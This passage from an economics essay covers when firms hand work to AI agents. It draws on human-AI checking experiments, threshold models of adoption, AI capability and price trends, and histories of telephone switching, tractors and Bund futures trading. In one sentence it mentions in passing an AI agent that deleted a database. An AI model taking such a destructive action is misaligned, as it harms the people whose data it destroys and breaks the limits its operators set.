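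Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study had one session, 30 trials and no practice. Only ten gave participants feedback on whether their answers were right. In those ten, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12 standard deviations, while in the rest they did worse by 0.17. The difference is uncertain, and no study varied the feedback experimentally, but it is still a good reason to doubt that an experienced checker would perform as badly as a newcomer in a laboratory. However, a checker at work may not get much feedback either, because the firm may never find out that she rejected a correct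 answer and substituted her own.

### Working with an AI instead of checking it

The strongest recent evidence for keeping people involved comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with a language model. People alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, GPT-4o alone 71%, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B alone 39%. People's accuracy was an estimated 24 percentage points higher when they worked with GPT-4o and 16 points higher when they worked with Llama. Those working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They also improved on questions that the AI could not solve by itself, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

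The same analysis gave a very different result for 1,621 people in an older experiment, who received advice and an explanation from an AI but could not talk to it. The advice helped them when the AI was right, but on every question it got wrong, they did worse than people without the advice. A checker who receives a finished piece of work is probably closer to the people in this older experiment. She could question the agent, but that takes time, and the firm may have handed over the task to save time. Both datasets use models that are now far behind the best, so they don't show whether dialogue still adds much when the AI rarely needs help.

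### Dividing the cases

A firm could check only some cases, letting the AI decide those where its confidence is high and giving people the rest. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this with online participants, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true and could search the web. GPT-4o, which had no internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The experiment first used 1,501 people to find the best way to divide the work, then tested several arrangements on new participants.

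| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever its estimate of the chance that a statement was true fell below 33% or above 69%. People did worse than the AI on those statements even when they could see its estimate, mainly because they were too confident in their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. But when the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time.

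Almost all the benefit of involving people came from giving them the right cases. Also showing them the AI's estimates for those cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The radiology experiment led to a similar recommendation, that either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone and few should go to a radiologist with AI help. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation across studies.

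The gain from dividing cases between people and an AI shrinks as the AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used the earlier participants' behaviour, rather than a new experiment, to estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate suggests that a firm could keep people on its uncertain cases for some time after they had stopped making much difference to its average accuracy.

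### Why a firm might stop part-way

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* argues that partial automation can remain the cheapest arrangement indefinitely, because the last improvements in an AI's accuracy cost far more than the first. A firm should therefore improve its AI only until the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and leave the remaining work to people.

A hypothetical firm spends $100,000 a year on staff for a task. An AI system that takes over half the work costs $10,000 a year, one that takes over 80% costs $25,000, and one that takes over everything costs $150,000. With the remaining wages added, the totals are $60,000, $45,000 and $150,000, so the firm automates 80% of the work. If ten such firms shared the cost of each system equally, the totals per firm would be $51,000, $22,500 and $15,000, and all ten would automate the task completely.

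The paper applies this reasoning to 420 visual tasks, using a survey of 3,778 experts and experiments on the cost of training computer vision systems. If each firm builds its own system, automation is worthwhile for about 11% of this work, measured by wages, and most of the savings come from partial automation. When many firms share a system, far more work becomes worth automating, and the AI takes over most of each task. General-purpose AI agents are already shared among many firms, so the 11% figure is probably a poor guide to them. Still, a firm may have to pay for its own testing and training data to make an agent reliable on unusual cases, and those costs could keep some people in the work.

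This is a good argument that a handover can be gradual, because the AI's share could rise as its cost falls. It doesn't support checking every output, because people in the model do the work that the AI leaves, whereas a checker reviews work that the AI has already done. The model also counts only savings in labour, so it leaves out any benefit from an AI being more accurate than the staff. A firm that cared about accuracy could have a reason to automate further than the model suggests.

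Athey, Bryan and Gans give a different reason to keep people in charge in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). In their theoretical model, learning about a case takes effort, and a person who expects the AI to decide has little reason to make that effort. A firm that needs the information she could find may therefore do better by letting her decide, even if the AI would choose better on the information it has. The firm may even prefer a less reliable AI, because a very reliable one would leave her little reason to investigate.

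The fact-checking experiment found this effect, but it was fairly weak. Participants who could see the AI's estimates put in about 10% less effort, measured by the time they took and how often they looked things up. They spent around 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. Even so, whenever a person made the decision, showing them the AI's full estimate gave the best results. The lost effort might matter more in work where finding the relevant facts takes a day instead of a minute. Someone with the power to reject an agent's work can also still approve it without reading it.

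### What a test of average accuracy leaves out

All these experiments mainly measure whether a person improves the average decision. Firms also keep checkers to prevent rare disasters, to have someone accountable for the result, or to preserve their ability to do the work. A checker could be worth keeping for any of these reasons even if they make decisions less accurate on average.

Suppose a firm's agent handles 10,000 cases with 96% accuracy. An ordinary mistake costs $100, but about once in 10,000 cases the agent makes one that costs $500,000. A human checker costs $2 a case and lowers accuracy to 95% by overruling correct answers. The 100 extra ordinary mistakes cost $10,000 and her wages cost $20,000, so she pays for herself if she stops at least 6% of the $500,000 mistakes. If she stops half of them, the firm saves an average of $220,000 per 10,000 cases after those costs.

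A trial on 10,000 cases would make the checker look like a liability. It would show the 100 extra mistakes but have a 37% chance of containing no disasters. Even if she stopped one, it would count as a single mistake in her measured accuracy, as with the agent that deleted a database. To find out whether she is worth keeping, the firm would have to measure how many serious failures she stops, perhaps by planting some among the ordinary cases. She may well stop very few, since people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens.

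The radiology experiment shows how much the cost of a mistake can change whether to keep a human involved. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should assess X-rays for one lung condition, assuming a radiologist's time costs $10 a patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should handle almost every case. As that cost rises, with the accuracy of the radiologists and the AI unchanged, the share of cases involving a radiologist rises to 51%, and in most of those cases the radiologist works without AI help.

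If the law requires a person to make the decision and answer for it, the firm cannot use the AI alone, so it needs to know whether the person does better with the AI than without it. The meta-analyses suggest that people usually do, and in the fact-checking experiment the AI's estimates raised people's accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. But a checker could approve only correct decisions and still be unable to explain them to a patient or a court.

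Staying in practice becomes useful only later, if the agent fails or the firm wants to take the work back. *AutoAnalysis* warns that its results don't show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. To stay in practice, a person probably needs to do some cases herself instead of approving the agent's answers. Giving her the cases the agent is unsure about would provide some practice, but she could still lose the ability to do the routine work, which is most of what she would have to take over if the agent stopped working.

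## When do many separate switches add up to a sudden change?

The four billing firms in the opening example each switched overnight, but the last switched fourteen months after the first. In an economy with many thousands of employers, whether such switches add up to a sudden change or a gradual one depends largely on how far apart the employers' performance thresholds are. Economists developed the basic model in the 1960s for the adoption of farm machinery.

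### Counting thresholds

Two American inventors patented mechanical reapers, which cut grain, in 1833 and 1834, but farmers didn't buy many until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation is that the Crimean War pushed up wheat prices. The economist Paul David proposed another, which an article from the Richmond Fed describes. A reaper costs about the same to own however much grain it cuts, but it saves labour on every acre, so it pays only on farms above a certain size. Most American farms were too small at first, but they grew as grain production moved to the Midwest, and the necessary size fell as labour there became more expensive relative to machines.

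In a made-up example, a reaper costs $30 a year to own and saves 60 cents an acre, so it pays on farms of more than 50 acres. If wages rise so that it saves 75 cents an acre, the threshold drops to 40 acres. Every farm between 40 and 50 acres now has a reason to buy a machine it previously rejected, and the size of the surge depends on how many such farms there are. David compared the threshold with the average farm. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, extended the model to use the whole distribution of farm sizes, and it reproduced the S-shaped path of adoption between 1850 and 1870. He found that better reaper design mattered more than larger farming operations or changes in the prices of labour and machines.

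The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Let *c* be the agents' capability on some scale, and let F(*c*) be the share of employers whose threshold is *c* or lower. If employers switch as soon as the agents reach their thresholds, F(*c*) is the share that has switched. When *c* rises steadily, adoption is fast where many thresholds lie close together.

If capability rises by 5 points a year and the thresholds follow a normal distribution, going from 10% to 90% adoption takes 2.56 × the standard deviation ÷ 5 years, because the middle 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. That is about five years if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about one year if it is 2 points.

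| Years before or after the agents reach the average threshold | Share switched, thresholds spread by 10 points | Share switched, thresholds spread by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 before | 16% | 0% |
| 1 before | 31% | 1% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 after | 69% | 99% |
| 2 after | 84% | 100% |

Both columns come from the same steady improvement in the agents. Someone who saw only the second column would probably assume there had been a breakthrough in the technology.

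The reaper also provides the best-known objection to this model. *Beyond the Threshold* (1995) uses new data on early buyers and finds surprisingly many small farmers among them. Local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaping services let farmers spread the cost of a machine, so a farmer's own acreage was a poor guide to whether buying one made sense.

A firm can pay for an AI agent by the case, and in that respect agents resemble the shared reaper. But connecting an agent to a firm's systems has a fixed cost, so at first only firms above a certain size gain from doing it. With the same $60,000 connection cost and one-year payback as before, the billing agent is worth connecting in month ten only at firms with at least 5,000 disputes a month. By month eighteen, the threshold falls to about 560. A software company could fill the role of the cooperative exchange by selling a ready-made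 connection to many small firms, which could then switch almost as early as the large ones.

### When rivals' switches count

So far we have assumed that each employer ignores what the others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied cases where people respond to each other, and defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. Imagine ten rival firms. The first will use agents even if nobody else does, the second once one other firm has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. All ten switch. Now let the second firm wait for two others instead of one, and the tenth for eight instead of nine. The average threshold is the same, but only the first firm switches. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on sudden change in many fields, also concludes from Granovetter's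 work that small changes in the distribution of thresholds can make the difference between full adoption and almost none.

Most employers probably care about both how capable the agents are and what their rivals do. In the example with a 10-point spread, suppose each firm's threshold falls as others switch, by a total of 10 points if they all do. Going from 10% to 90% adoption then takes 3.5 years instead of five. If the total effect is 20 points, it takes 1.9 years. If it is 30 points, adoption rises gradually to about 27% and then jumps to about 90% without any further improvement in the agents, because each firm that switches leads more than one other to switch. The jump would still take as long as firms need to notice that others have switched and to reorganise.

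Competition between firms can also make adoption sudden, even when their thresholds vary widely. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (2026) simulates firms that are persuaded to adopt by seeing adopters outperform them. A minority of very receptive firms can start a cascade that would not start if every firm had the average threshold. A few well-connected firms are much more effective at starting cascades than the same number chosen at random. These results come from a simulation, but the mechanism is plausible for AI, where a firm can announce that its agents handle most customer queries long before outsiders can check how well they do it.

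### Prices, releases and stakes

AI companies usually release a new model to customers everywhere at about the same time, so capability rises in steps. If the agents in the table gained their 5 points a year in a single release, one release could raise the share of employers past their thresholds from 11% to 89% when the thresholds are closely spaced. The same release would raise it only from 40% to 60% when they are widely spread.

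Prices fall in steps too, and very quickly by some measures. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimate that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, in January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 5-fold a year two years later.

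That estimate follows the cheapest model at each score, which may not be the one a firm uses. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compared posted prices across the whole range of models and adjusted them for capability. The price per token (a short piece of text, the unit AI companies charge by) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Half of the total fall came in two months, when new models arrived. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives more weight to the models people use most and puts the fall at 71% a year. Both find that the prices of existing models barely change, so a firm has to keep moving to newer models to get most of the benefit.

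Employers ultimately care about the cost of a finished task, and the evidence that this cost has fallen is weaker. Zhu's data don't establish a fall once he adjusts for quality, though they cover too few of the cheapest models to test the 13-fold figure. If an agent uses ten times as many tokens to finish a case, the extra tokens can cancel out a year of falling prices.

Falling prices can move firms' thresholds apart, as the billing example shows, but they can also bring them together. Suppose two firms each lose $100 per error, like the firm in that example. The agent costs $1 a case at the first firm and $9 at the second, where cases involve long documents. The first will accept an error rate of up to 11%, and the second up to 3%. After a 13-fold fall in price, both limits are between 11% and 12%, and the gap between the firms' switches shrinks from eight months to less than one.

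If the agent cost $10 a case, the same as staff, the four firms that lose between $60 and $1,000 per error would all wait until its error rate fell to 2%, which is the staff's rate. At $1 a case, the firm that loses $1,000 per error would still wait until the rate fell to about 3%, but the firm that loses $60 would switch at about 17%. Cheaper AI therefore removes differences in what firms pay for it, but makes the timing of their switch depend more on how much its mistakes cost them.

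Liability has a similar effect to high stakes. A hospital that must pay for an agent's mistakes will wait longer than a shop that can refund a customer. Regulation can delay firms in one industry or country while others go ahead, which spreads adoption out. But a single rule can also lead to a sudden change. If agents improve past most firms' thresholds while a regulator forbids them from settling disputes, all those firms will have a reason to switch as soon as the regulator lifts the ban. A standard contract from a large insurer could have the same effect by making liability predictable for thousands of firms at once.

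Nobody seems to have directly measured how employers' thresholds for AI agents are distributed. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) calls research on how AI spreads surprisingly underdeveloped and finds only a few quantitative models of it. Researchers know much more about the rise in capability, which is the other half of the calculation.

### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens and colleagues studied whether AI improves in "crashing waves" or "rising tides". In a crashing wave, a model goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while still failing at much longer ones. In a rising tide, its success rate improves on short and long tasks together.

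The team used GPT-4 to find 11,768 tasks in the O\*NET database in which AI might save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained scenarios for most of these tasks. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings of written answers to 12,078 scenarios from 6,648 tasks, with five of the 41 models answering each scenario. The raters were in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation, and the team didn't tell them that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would judge it. The main results count a score of 7 or more, which means usable without edits, as a success.

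The main result is that success depends only weakly on the length of the task. When a task takes a person ten times as long, the log-odds of a usable answer (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by 0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. In about half of the occupational groups, length made no detectable difference. Average success ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the scenarios covered only the written parts of the job. Newer models were better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, whereas making a model larger helped mostly with short tasks.

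Success falls much more steeply with task length in data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's data, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times as much as in their own data. At that slope, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on one task would succeed only 34% of the time on a task ten times as long.

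METR's trend implies an even steeper slope for individual models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks they now complete half the time after two more doublings, or 14 months, which gives a slope of about −2.3. The exact figure is uncertain. When METR (2026) recalculated the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

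Mertens and colleagues think the most likely reason the two studies disagree is that they tested different types of work. METR's software tasks mostly have a definite right answer that a program can check, and one mistake can ruin a long chain of steps. A memo or lesson plan can still be usable if it contains a weak paragraph. METR's inclusion of very short tasks doesn't seem to explain the gap, because removing the shortest ones hardly changed its slope. Errors in Mertens and colleagues' own estimates of task length would have to be implausibly large, typically more than fivefold, to explain it.

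Inconsistent grading could also flatten the curve. If raters accepted 30% of bad answers and rejected 20% of good ones, the measured curve near 60% would be half as steep as the true one. This would make AI progress look slower than it is, though it would not explain a fourfold difference by itself.

If the trend continues, the team expects frontier models to give usable answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, or 78% to 91% of the time if the answer has to be better than an average worker's. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. However, the newest models in the study date from August 2025, and the tests left out much of what agents now do. Each model received all the information it needed and wrote one answer of at most 700 words. It couldn't open a file, look up a customer or ask a colleague. Mertens himself warned, in Murray's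 *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates are not the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

### What a rising tide means for adoption

The study's coefficients suggest that a rising tide could lead to either gradual or sudden adoption. In its model of frontier systems, the log-odds of success rise by 0.411 a year and fall by 0.308 for each tenfold increase in task length. The table below compares the implications of these two coefficients with those of METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. These are new calculations that neither group reports, and they assume that both trends continue.

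| | Rising tide (Mertens and colleagues) | Crashing wave (METR's trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in the length of task that meets a fixed success rate | 22-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Time for one kind of task to go from 60% to 95% success | 6.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Delay between half-hour tasks and 25-hour tasks reaching the same success rate | 15 months | 3.3 years |

With the flat curve, AI improves slowly at each kind of task, but its success rates on short and long tasks are never far apart. About 80% of the scenarios in the study would take a person between half an hour and 25 hours. If every employer required the same success rate, and only length made a task hard, AI would pass that rate on almost all of this work within 15 months. With METR's steeper curve, workers on any one kind of task would have less warning, but the change would take longer to spread from short tasks to long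 ones. In that sense, a rising tide could produce the more sudden change across an economy.

Task difficulty depends on more than length, and employers require different success rates. Suppose they all have tasks of the same difficulty, but 10% of them would accept a success rate of 80%, while 90% would accept a rate of 99%. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, adoption would take nearly eight years to go from 10% to 90%. If the two success rates were 88% and 92% instead, it would take 13 months. At METR's pace, the two periods would be 2.7 years and about five months. In this example, the spread of required success rates affects the length of the transition more than the choice of study does.

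Even a slow rise in the success rate on one kind of task may hide abrupt changes. A 60% success rate could mean that the AI has a 60% chance of succeeding on every case, or that it always succeeds on 60% of cases and always fails on the rest. If the rate then rises to 70%, the first AI has become slightly better at every case, while the second has gone from always failing to always succeeding on a tenth of all cases, which is a sudden change for the people who handle them. Mertens and colleagues can't distinguish these possibilities because each model answered each scenario only once.

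METR runs each task several times, and its results fall between the two extremes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks also become feasible in batches. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model that becomes good enough for one of these tasks may therefore soon be good enough for many of the others.

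The evidence is thinnest at the success rates that cautious employers would demand. METR doesn't publish the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. An employer with high stakes would have to run its own test, and would need to see about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time.

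## Did earlier automation arrive suddenly or slowly?

Researchers know little about employers' thresholds for AI agents, but a good deal about how older machines spread. The three cases below have records good enough to separate the pace of automation at one site from the pace across the industry. Jones does not make this distinction in his essay on horses.

| Case | What machines took over | Pace at one site | Pace across the industry |
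|---|---|---|---|
| US telephone switching (AT&T) | Connecting local calls | A few minutes, after two to three years of preparation | 59 years, from 1919 to 1978 |
| US farm tractors | Pulling and powering farm implements | Often years, with horses and tractors on the same farm | About 50 years, from 1910 to 1960 |
| German Bund futures | Bringing buyers and sellers together | One order at a time, since a trader with access to both exchanges could use either | Seven slow years, then about 18 months |

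### The telephone exchange at midnight

In the early telephone network, a caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1889, Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this job. The caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses down the line to move switches at the exchange and complete the circuit.

In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examine why AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, took almost a century to finish adopting automatic switching. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, when a witness before Congress expected complete mechanisation "in a few years". AT&T did not replace its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California,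 until June 4, 1978.

According to *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020), AT&T typically spent two to three years preparing to change a telephone exchange to dial. It had to get regulators' approval, prepare the machinery, and distribute dial telephones and new directories. But workers then moved the wires from the switchboard to the machines in a few minutes. In cities of under 100,000 people, everyone usually changed to dial at once, while larger cities changed one exchange at a time.

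Part of the delay before 1919 was technical. In trials in the early 1900s, AT&T found that automatic switching brought no material savings and no better service. The company then tested it almost continuously from 1907, but the machines took another decade to match operators on speed and errors.

But AT&T had also built the rest of its business around operators. The operator who took a call also timed it, wrote the billing ticket and helped callers who were lost or had a bad line. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number. They couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only digits, so AT&T eventually added letters to let them spell the start of it. AT&T also had to teach the public to dial, find other staff to do the operators' other tasks, and persuade regulators to accept a business that spent less on wages and more on capital.

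Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a firm in which every other activity depends on one task, such as call switching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of billing, including the switching it depends on, costs $100 before any savings. Automating either task saves $10. The firm saves another $15 if people do both tasks or machines do both, because the tasks then fit together. With people doing both, the cost is $85. If the firm automates only the switching, it saves $10 but loses the $15, so the cost rises to $90. If it automates both, the cost falls to $65.

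More generally, if the value of a good fit ($15 here) exceeds the saving on one task ($10), automating only the shared task never pays, however cheap the machine is to install. The firm waits, then changes everything together. At AT&T, clerks seem to have taken over some of the operators' paperwork, so not everything around the switchboard was automated. The $15 is better read as the value of having redesigned the surrounding work, whether people or machines then do that work.

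In the chaining model, dependence between steps led a firm to hand over an analysis that the AI usually got wrong. At AT&T, dependence between tasks delayed the adoption of a machine that could already do the job. In both cases the firm ends up changing several things at once, but a forecast based only on how well a machine does each task could predict the change too early or too late.

### Why the last exchange took until 1978

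Once AT&T had a working template, the size of each local market largely determined when the company automated it. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so 45,000 subscribers can form more than a billion pairs. Connecting calls by hand was therefore much harder in large cities, where operators had to learn more exchanges and pass calls through more switchboards.

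Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual switching as proportional to the square of the number of subscribers. On this assumption, a town with a tenth of a city's subscribers would gain only a hundredth as much from the machines, whereas a farm with a tenth of the land would gain a tenth as much from a reaper. Employers' thresholds for adopting the machines therefore varied widely. By 1940, AT&T and the small independent companies had introduced dial service in 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest.

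A town's size only partly explained when it switched. Local managers chose their own dates. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might make it a poor guide to firms that face competition. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulation encouraged AT&T to buy machinery, because it could use the expense to justify higher prices. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows what would have happened under competition. Feigenbaum and Gross consider that question hard to settle.

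### What happened to the operators

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately. The total number of operators fell less, by nearly half, because people still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. This work was more complex, and the women who did it tended to be older. The companies also employed slightly more managers and quality-control staff than before, so each manager supervised fewer people.

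These local losses did not show up in national employment figures for a decade because the telephone network was growing so fast. The number of operators in the industry kept rising until about 1930, when it reached 180,000, even though a third of AT&T's telephones were on dial by then.

Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch because many of the women had married and changed their names. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods. Operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators at the next census than those in cities that had not, a reduction of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women still working, the cutover moved roughly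 one in ten into a lower-paying occupation.

Women who reached working age after the cutover did better. Operator jobs had made up about 2% of employment for young, white, American-born women, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in the share of this group who worked. Their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. However, secretarial and restaurant work grew enough to replace most of those jobs, and newspapers carried about 20% more advertisements for typists and waitresses. In the cities that suffered most in the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after a cutover.

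Advance notice may have helped the younger women, who had time to choose a different course or career. It also gave AT&T time to reduce its staff. Up to 40% of operators left each year anyway, and at that rate an exchange that stopped hiring permanent staff would lose half of them in about 16 months. The company hired temporary operators to cover the last months before a cutover. In their 2022 revision, Feigenbaum and Gross thought it unlikely that machines would take 2% of local jobs with less warning than the operators had. Much of that warning came from the need to install equipment, and an employer doesn't need to install any before using an AI agent.

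### How fast did the horses go?

Figures in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri) suggest that Jones is about right that 90% of American horses disappeared, but wrong that this happened between 1930 and 1950. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, a fall of 88%, or about 5% a year. Jones's figures imply 11% a year. The Department of Agriculture figures mentioned earlier put the fall at about 70% by 1950, so the steepest percentage decline came in the 1950s, after the period he describes. Cars also replaced some of these horses, so tractors were not the only cause.

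The tractor spread slowly, and Manuelli and Seshadri built a model that reproduces this quite closely from the actual prices, wages, interest rates and quality of tractors. Farmers in the model can rent any machine or animal, have no trouble borrowing, and always choose the cheapest mix. Manuelli and Seshadri therefore disagree with earlier economists, who had calculated how large a farm needed to be for a tractor to pay and concluded that farmers in the 1920s were slower to buy tractors than they should have been.

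Better tractors and changes in farm wages had the most effect on how quickly farmers adopted tractors. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, while the average price changed little after inflation. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took more labour, so higher wages made horses more expensive to use. The model predicts about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and far fewer than there actually were throughout the period if quality is held at its 1910 level.

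The model's good fit is only moderately strong evidence, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the data for 1910 and 1960, and adjusted farm productivity so that total output was correct for the years in between. The model also predicts a steeper fall in the number of horses after 1940 than really happened. Still, it shows that adoption can take decades even when nobody is ignorant, short of credit or stubborn.

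The model also helps explain why farms did not switch all at once when tractors became cheaper to use than horses. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate that the elasticity of substitution between tractor power and horse power was 5.46, so a 1% fall in the relative cost of tractor power raised its use relative to horse power by about 5.5%. The relative cost of tractor power had to fall by about 55% for farmers to go from using nine units of horse power per unit of tractor power to using nine units of tractor power per unit of horse power. In the billing example, people and the agent are perfect substitutes, so the slightest cost advantage moves every case.

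Tractors and horses were imperfect substitutes partly because early tractors couldn't do much of the work. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2016) distinguishes how many users a technology has from how many uses it has. Ford's Fordson, which appeared in 1917, was small and cheap, but it sat too low to cultivate crops planted in rows, such as corn and cotton. A corn farmer could plough with it but still needed horses to weed between the rows. International Harvester solved this in 1925 with the Farmall, which had high clearance and adjustable wheels. International Harvester's executives had voted to stop funding the project in 1921, and only the company's president saved it.

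In county records, tractor adoption between 1925 and 1930 rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for every additional 1% of farmland planted with wheat, and had no relationship with the amount of corn. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed. Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as quickly in corn country as in wheat country, the Midwest would have had about 26% more tractors by 1930.

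Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, likewise argue that farms used both horses and tractors for so long largely because early tractors were limited. They also treat the change as a decision about when to replace existing equipment, and conclude that it came far sooner than historians had thought. The number of horses can lag behind such decisions, because a farmer who has decided not to replace his horses may keep working them for years.

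So Jones's claim describes the automation of a single task better than it describes the replacement of the horse. A farmer with a new Fordson tractor may well have stopped ploughing with horses within one season. But horses did several tasks, and they stayed on the farm until machines could do enough of them.

### The market that moved to Frankfurt

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. In the 1990s, futures on ten-year German government bonds, known as Bunds, were among the most heavily traded contracts in the world. Most of the trading took place at LIFFE, a London exchange where traders shouted offers across a pit. In 1990, a group of German banks founded a rival exchange in Frankfurt, the DTB (later Eurex), where traders used screens. People still decided what to buy and sell, but computers took over matching buyers with sellers.

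*Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (Pirrong, 2005) traces how trade moved from LIFFE to the DTB in Frankfurt. The DTB had 24% of the trade by 1993 and about 35% at the start of 1997. LIFFE lost just over one percentage point a month during 1997, then eight points a month from January to July 1998. By October, Frankfurt had more than 99.9% of the trade. Newspaper figures from the time start higher but show the same collapse. The Independent reported that LIFFE's share fell from 75% to 10% in twelve months.

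The shift accelerated because traders want to be where other traders are. In a busy market, someone can sell many contracts without pushing the price down much. Pirrong estimated how this effect on price changed with daily trading volume on the two exchanges. A fall from 200,000 contracts a day to 120,000 made little difference, but a fall from 120,000 to 40,000 made large trades much more expensive. An exchange could therefore lose a good deal of its business without much harm, but beyond some point each departure gave the remaining traders a stronger reason to leave, much as in Granovetter's model.

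For that to happen, Frankfurt still had to come close to matching London. The German banks that owned the DTB sent it their own orders for years, which kept it going while London was the better market. In October 1997, an order for 100 contracts still cost about $4 less per contract in London, including fees. Frankfurt's market then deepened, and in January 1998 the DTB cut its fees so far that large traders paid nothing for each extra contract. For those traders, the same order now cost about 50 cents less per contract in Frankfurt. LIFFE did not cut its own fees until late March. Pirrong estimates that the cost difference that tipped the market was around 3% of total trading costs.

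The most common measure of market quality, the spread between the prices at which traders can buy and sell, gave little warning. It stayed stable in London until LIFFE's share had fallen below 20%. By Pirrong's estimates, large trades there began to cost more in March, when LIFFE still had between 30% and 40% of the market.

The trading floor did not empty at once. As on the farm, people kept the work that machines handled less well. In April 1998, when London's share of Bund trading had fallen to 19%, The Independent reported that LIFFE's volume in short-term interest-rate contracts was up 58% for the year so far. An exchange spokesperson said those contracts were more complex and better suited to the pit.

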